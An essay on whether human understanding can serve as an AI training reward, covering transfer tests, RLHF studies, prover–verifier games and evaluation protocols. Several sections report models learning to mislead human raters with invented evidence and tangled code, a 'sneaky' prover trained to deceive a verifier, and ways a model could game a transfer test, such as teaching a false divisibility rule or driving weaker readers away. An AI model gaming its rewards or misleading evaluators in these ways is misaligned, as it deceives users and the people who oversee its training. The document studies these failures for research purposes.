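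People might still learn mathematics for pleasure. Gowers suggests that experts could choose the best of a huge number of AI-generated results and write books about them, then wonders why a later model couldn't talk to each reader about their tastes and background and write the ideal textbook for them. These readers might each understand a great deal, but if no two of them had learned the same things, they would have nobody to discuss mathematics with, and it would stop being a shared activity. Gowers adds that a benevolent model could solve this by deliberately teaching many people the same topics, though a model capable of such social engineering would raise its own safety issues.

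## Whether understanding can be a training target

Nobody has a program that can check understanding the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. Anyone who wants to make understanding a training target therefore needs another grader, and a model must not be able to score highly on it without helping people understand. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured what Turkish students could do once they no longer had a chatbot. A developer could measure the same thing in a model's users and reward the model for the result.

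Developers could reward at least four things:

| Reward | How the grader scores an answer | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check | A kernel accepts or rejects the proof | Whether anyone can follow it |
| Users' ratings | Users say how good the answer seems | Whether it is right, and whether they learned from it |
| Ease of checking | A weaker checker tries to tell right answers from wrong ones | Whether the checker could solve the next problem |
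| Transfer test | People who have read the answer try new problems without AI | Whether the answer itself is right |

Only the transfer test measures what people can do with an idea afterwards. To use it as a reward, a developer has to turn it into a number. One candidate is the gain,

*G* = (mean unaided score after using the system) − (mean unaided score after a comparison activity).

The comparison activity might be reading a textbook, or working on the problem alone for the same length of time. If scores run from 0 to 1, a *G* of 0.1 means that people who used the system scored ten percentage points higher than people who did the comparison activity.

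A model could also teach a falsehood very well, so the reward has to include correctness:

reward = *C* + λ*G*.

Here *C* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ is the weight the developer gives to learning. If λ is 0, the model earns reward only for right answers. As long as λ is below 1, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, however much people learn from the wrong one. The learning gains from the two answers are measured against the same comparison score, so they differ by at most 1. Once multiplied by λ, that difference is less than the 1 a right answer earns for being right.

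### When ratings and learning disagree

In this invented example, a model writes two correct explanations of why 37 divides the calculator numbers. The smooth one gives the algebra in four easy lines. The other is the kind of motivated explanation Grant Sanderson wants, and it lets readers make a wrong guess before giving the algebra. Each explanation goes to a different group of readers, who rate it out of 5 and take a test without AI a week later. A third group spends the same time doing the 16 divisions.

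| Activity | Average rating | Test score | *G* | Reward if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth explanation | 4.6 | 52% | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Guess first, then algebra | 3.9 | 64% | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Sixteen divisions | – | 50% | – | – |

Training on ratings would push the model towards the smooth explanation, and training on the combined reward would push it towards the other one. A check for correctness alone would score them equally. The comparison group doesn't affect which explanation scores higher, since *G* subtracts the group's score from both, but it does show that the smooth explanation is hardly better than doing without AI.

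Real readers' preferences can conflict with their test results in this way. The English students preferred using a chatbot to taking notes but learned less from it. But developers can't assume that a more demanding explanation teaches more, so someone has to test how much readers learn. The US college students who first got hints learned less than those who immediately got an answer and explanation.

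### What it costs to test people

A kernel gives the same verdict on a proof every time, but people's scores vary for many reasons besides the explanation they read. Take a test with a single question, which 60 per cent of people can answer after one explanation and 50 per cent after another. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent risk of reporting one that isn't there. To achieve that, they need

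*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

people in each group. Comparing two explanations therefore takes about 770 people, whereas a kernel needs to check a proof only once. If the difference were five points instead of ten, each group would need about 1,560 people. A longer test helps, because luck on individual questions evens out. If people's scores typically varied by about 25 points around the average, 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

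An algorithm can learn from unreliable scores if it gets enough of them, so training doesn't require a clear winner in every comparison. A developer might collect 100,000 explanations and show each to one reader, who spends 20 minutes reading it and taking a test. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $670,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

Time and the supply of readers are harder problems. If readers are tested a week after the explanation, the reward is also delayed by a week, and a model that learns over hundreds of rounds would take years to train. Someone who has understood a theorem also can't come to a second explanation of it fresh. For a new result in an advanced field, there may not be 385 people in the world with the background to follow any explanation. Developers would probably have to train on school and university material and hope that the model also learned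 to explain new results.

### Rewarding people's approval

Asking users what they think of an answer is much cheaper. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The developer then rewards the first model for answers that the second predicts people will like.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes models more accurate or only more persuasive. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People in a pilot study had checked code mostly by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests available. Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each,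 and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

| What the model did | What its reward imitated | Rise in people's approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions | Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0%, rising to 65.1% |
| Answered questions | Preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7%, rising to 70.2% |
| Wrote programs | Simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, rising to 47.9% |

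The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The question-answering model now invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled programs that people struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

The researchers also tried rewarding the models for correctness alone. The question-answering model, whose reward then didn't depend on its explanations, got more answers right, but people generally found the explanations unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure.

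Later work has cast doubt on the main results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

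So the figures in the table are a poor guide to how far ordinary training misleads people, also because the models were small even for 2024. But the objection to ratings as a measure of understanding doesn't depend on those figures. Users give ratings before anyone knows what they can do without the model, so training on ratings doesn't reward a model for teaching them more than they notice.

### Rewarding answers that are easy to check

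Researchers at OpenAI tried a reward that needs no human graders during training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions. The verifier, which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it, estimates whether they are right. Each round of training has two steps:

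1. The verifier practises telling right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The sneaky solutions can have a confident tone and a tidy layout, so the verifier can't rely on either. As the verifier gets better at finding errors, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weak checker can see are free of errors. Unlike a judge in a debate, the verifier sees one solution at a time and no rebuttal.

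For comparison, the researchers rewarded a prover only for right answers. Its answers were usually right, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible by the end. Seventy-five people then judged solutions from the different provers, with 45 seconds for each. They were slower and less accurate on the answer-only prover's solutions than on those from the model before this training. They did about as well on the helpful prover's solutions as on the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model.

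However, the prover trained for legibility solved fewer problems than the answer-only prover. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60 per cent for the legible prover and 80 per cent for the answer-only prover. According to OpenAI's summary of Kirchner and colleagues' work, the method achieved about half of the possible improvement.

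The method also needs a verifier of roughly the right ability. When the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't get better at resisting sneaky solutions, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Poor training settings might explain both failures. If they don't, the method could stop working as models get further ahead of the people who check them.

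Another possible drawback is that the sneaky role trains a model to deceive. In a pilot study with ten people, sneaky solutions from later rounds were harder to catch, although the researchers warn that the study's design may have affected the result.

The experiment measured legibility rather than understanding. The prover's instructions were to explain each solution so as to "maximize [the user's] understanding of the problem", but its reward depended only on the answer and the verifier. Nobody tested whether the 75 people could solve a similar problem afterwards.

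### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method reduced accuracy more than necessary because it used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested training one model to find answers and another to turn its working into something people can check. Kim and Lee have since done this. They trained a solver only for correctness, then kept it fixed while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator has a "sneaky" role as well as one in which it is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and for convincing the verifier when that answer is right.

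| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model with ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The legibility tax almost disappears on these figures. That would support leaving the answer-finding system unchanged and having a second system explain its results.

The result needs repeating on stronger models, though. The solver was a small model from 2023 working on school maths. The single model also had no private space to work out an answer before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee say this may have been a major reason for its low score. They noticed that the translator's solutions became shorter and better organised, but didn't test the solutions on people. The translator also had all the solver's working, which people who explain a proof later may lack.

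### Using simulated students

In both experiments a weak model stood in for a human checker. Developers could also use weak models in place of students. A model can take a test at any time, and a developer can reset it to before it read an explanation, which isn't possible with a person. The same simulated student could therefore try both explanations of the calculator numbers.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tried something close to this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models, on competition maths, graduate-level science, and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. They showed a weak model the beginning of each piece and asked it to finish the problem, then repeated this with more and more of the reasoning. A piece scored well if even its early parts helped the weak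 model reach the right answer.

The most accurate of the 12 models ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped others, so a model that solves problems well may not help others solve them. But the models that ranked third and fourth for accuracy ranked first and third for helping, and the overall relationship between accuracy and helping was only moderately negative. Longer reasoning tended to help more. Roytburg and colleagues also looked at three reward models, which developers use to predict the quality of answers during training. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the reward models' scores had almost no relation to how much the reasoning helped. Training on such scores would therefore do little to make a model's reasoning more useful to others.

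When the researchers measure what they call "transfer utility", the weak model works on the same problem with part of the solution in front of it, so this isn't a transfer test in the sense used here. A closer approximation would let the weak model learn from an explanation, then give it a new problem without the explanation. Google DeepMind's chess researchers did something similar when they checked that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn a concept before teaching that concept to grandmasters.

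Researchers don't yet know whether people learn from the same explanations as models do. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people, and they caution that what helps a weak model may not help a person. Students can get bored, and they have read far less than a model has. A model may also share patterns with the model that wrote the explanation, and so follow a shortcut that would confuse a human reader.

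The safest use of simulated students may be to shortlist explanations. For example, they could cut 1,000 explanations down to two, and the developer could then recruit 770 people to compare those. The developer would have to keep checking that simulated students and people agree, because training would steadily push the model towards explanations that work better on simulated students than on people.

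### How a model could game a transfer test

Gaming a transfer test is harder than flattering a user, but a model could still raise *G* without helping anyone understand. For example, it could guess the likely questions and drill readers on them. A developer can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them often.

Teaching a false rule is harder to detect. A model might tell readers that 37 divides a six-digit palindrome whenever its first three digits sum to a multiple of 3. This rule works for all 16 calculator numbers and for two of the test numbers used earlier, 135531 (which 37 divides) and 133331 (which it doesn't). A reader who had learned only this rule would therefore seem to understand.

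The rule fails for 114411. Its first three digits add up to 6, but they aren't evenly spaced, and dividing the number by 37 leaves a remainder of 7. A good tester would include that number only if they had already thought of the false rule. Asking readers to explain their answers would also expose the false rule, but someone then has to grade the explanations. If no person understands a result yet, perhaps nobody knows which numbers to include.

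A model can also raise the pass rate by driving away weaker readers. Say 100 people start and 60 would pass the test. If 20 of the other 40 give up before taking it, the pass rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent, though nobody has learned more. Developers can prevent this by counting everyone who started, but they then have to estimate how the missing people would have done.

Finally, a model could make people work much longer than they wanted to. Comparing it with a textbook used for the same length of time would show whether people learned more from the model, but not whether they could spare the time. A developer might therefore also have to reduce the model's reward according to how long people spend with it.

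### A protocol for measuring what AI leaves behind

Christoph Trattner of the University of Bergen has worked out how to run such a test carefully. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, is concerned with AI tools that help people judge whether claims they see online are true. The main measure, the epistemic transfer effect, has the same form as *G*. Researchers randomly assign people to one of four activities:

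- An AI system gives its verdict on each claim, with an explanation.
- The system shows the evidence and asks for the person's own judgement before it gives the same verdict.
- People practise judging claims without AI.
- People do something unrelated for the same length of time.

After perhaps one or two weeks, everyone judges new claims without AI. Trattner uses invented scores to show why the choice of comparison matters: 70 per cent after using AI, 70 per cent after practice and 60 per cent after the unrelated activity. The AI system's effect is then ten points compared with the unrelated activity, but zero compared with practice. A company could make a fairly ordinary system look educational by choosing the weaker comparison.

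A second measure, the tool-removal cost, is how much better people do with the tool than without it immediately after practice. If this difference is 20 points and the lasting effect is no different from that of ordinary practice, Trattner calls the result "verification on loan". People judge claims much better while they have the tool, but using it has taught them no more than ordinary practice would have.

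One study that Trattner describes shows how much work a single comparison can take. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to see the AI's verdict first, to see the evidence first, or to practise with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them came back and judged 16 new claims each. People who had seen the verdict first scored slightly higher than those who had seen the evidence first, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the study couldn't show that the two versions were equally good either. A developer choosing between two designs might accept that uncertainty, but training a model involves a huge number of such choices.

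Trattner proposes the protocol for evaluating systems rather than training them, and only where people will need the skill later, since a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. Companies could run it on a finished model before release, as they do with safety tests. It could also help them build a training reward that doesn't require testing people on every explanation. If several thousand readers took delayed tests, a developer could train a second model to predict *G* from the text of an explanation, much as reward models now predict ratings. The model trained on this reward could learn to write explanations that the predictor scores too highly, so the developer would need to keep testing people.

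### Designing systems so that people can learn

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites small-scale work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who optimised AI advice for both the accuracy of people's decisions and their learning. Learning improved less consistently than accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, would build understanding into the design of the whole system. They consider a task that AI can do and check more reliably than people can, and give four reasons why people may still need to understand it: to work out what they want, to act on a result or repair it, to govern choices they share with others, or to satisfy their curiosity. They therefore want designers to specify at the outset who needs to understand what, for which of these purposes, and how deeply.

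One of their designs lets people learn alongside the AI without slowing it down. In a hypothetical example, an AI system repairs a fault in a computer service, and the repair goes live as soon as it passes its checks. Meanwhile, an engineer recreates the fault in a separate copy of the service and tries other repairs. If the next decision depends on the engineer's understanding, the engineer has to demonstrate it before making that decision, while all other work continues.

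With this arrangement, people don't have to wait for an explanation, and the engineer gets the practice with errors that programmers in Anthropic's trial missed out on when AI wrote their code. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that learning takes resources and that people may pass an assessment with rehearsed answers rather than understanding. They have tried their approach only on two imagined cases, so there is no evidence yet that people would understand more with it.

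None of this requires developers to change what they reward an answer-finding model for. But some model still has to be good at explaining, because a separate copy of the service won't help the engineer learn much if the only record of the repair is code that nobody can follow.

### What AI companies already aim at

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company lists human agency among the five values that now guide it, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. OpenAI also says it is exploring ways to train models to grasp why these principles matter. The document is therefore meant to influence training, but agency isn't the same as understanding. When a nurse wants to check a dose, a model can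 respect the nurse's agency by giving only the number.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with people's reliance on AI. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce and grade training data, but a grader can see only the conversation, so the grade doesn't reflect whether the person could write the code a week later.

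Tutoring modes began mainly as product design. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, it said the mode used instructions for its existing models to ask questions and give hints. It planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. Anthropic and Google offer similar modes. Students have to choose to use these modes, and can usually get a direct answer by switching back to the ordinary chatbot.

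In 2024 Google reported that it had trained LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model, to follow instructions about how to teach, and that experts in teaching preferred its tutoring to that of other leading models. These experts are probably better judges of an explanation than the students reading it, but their preferences can't show what a student will be able to do alone.
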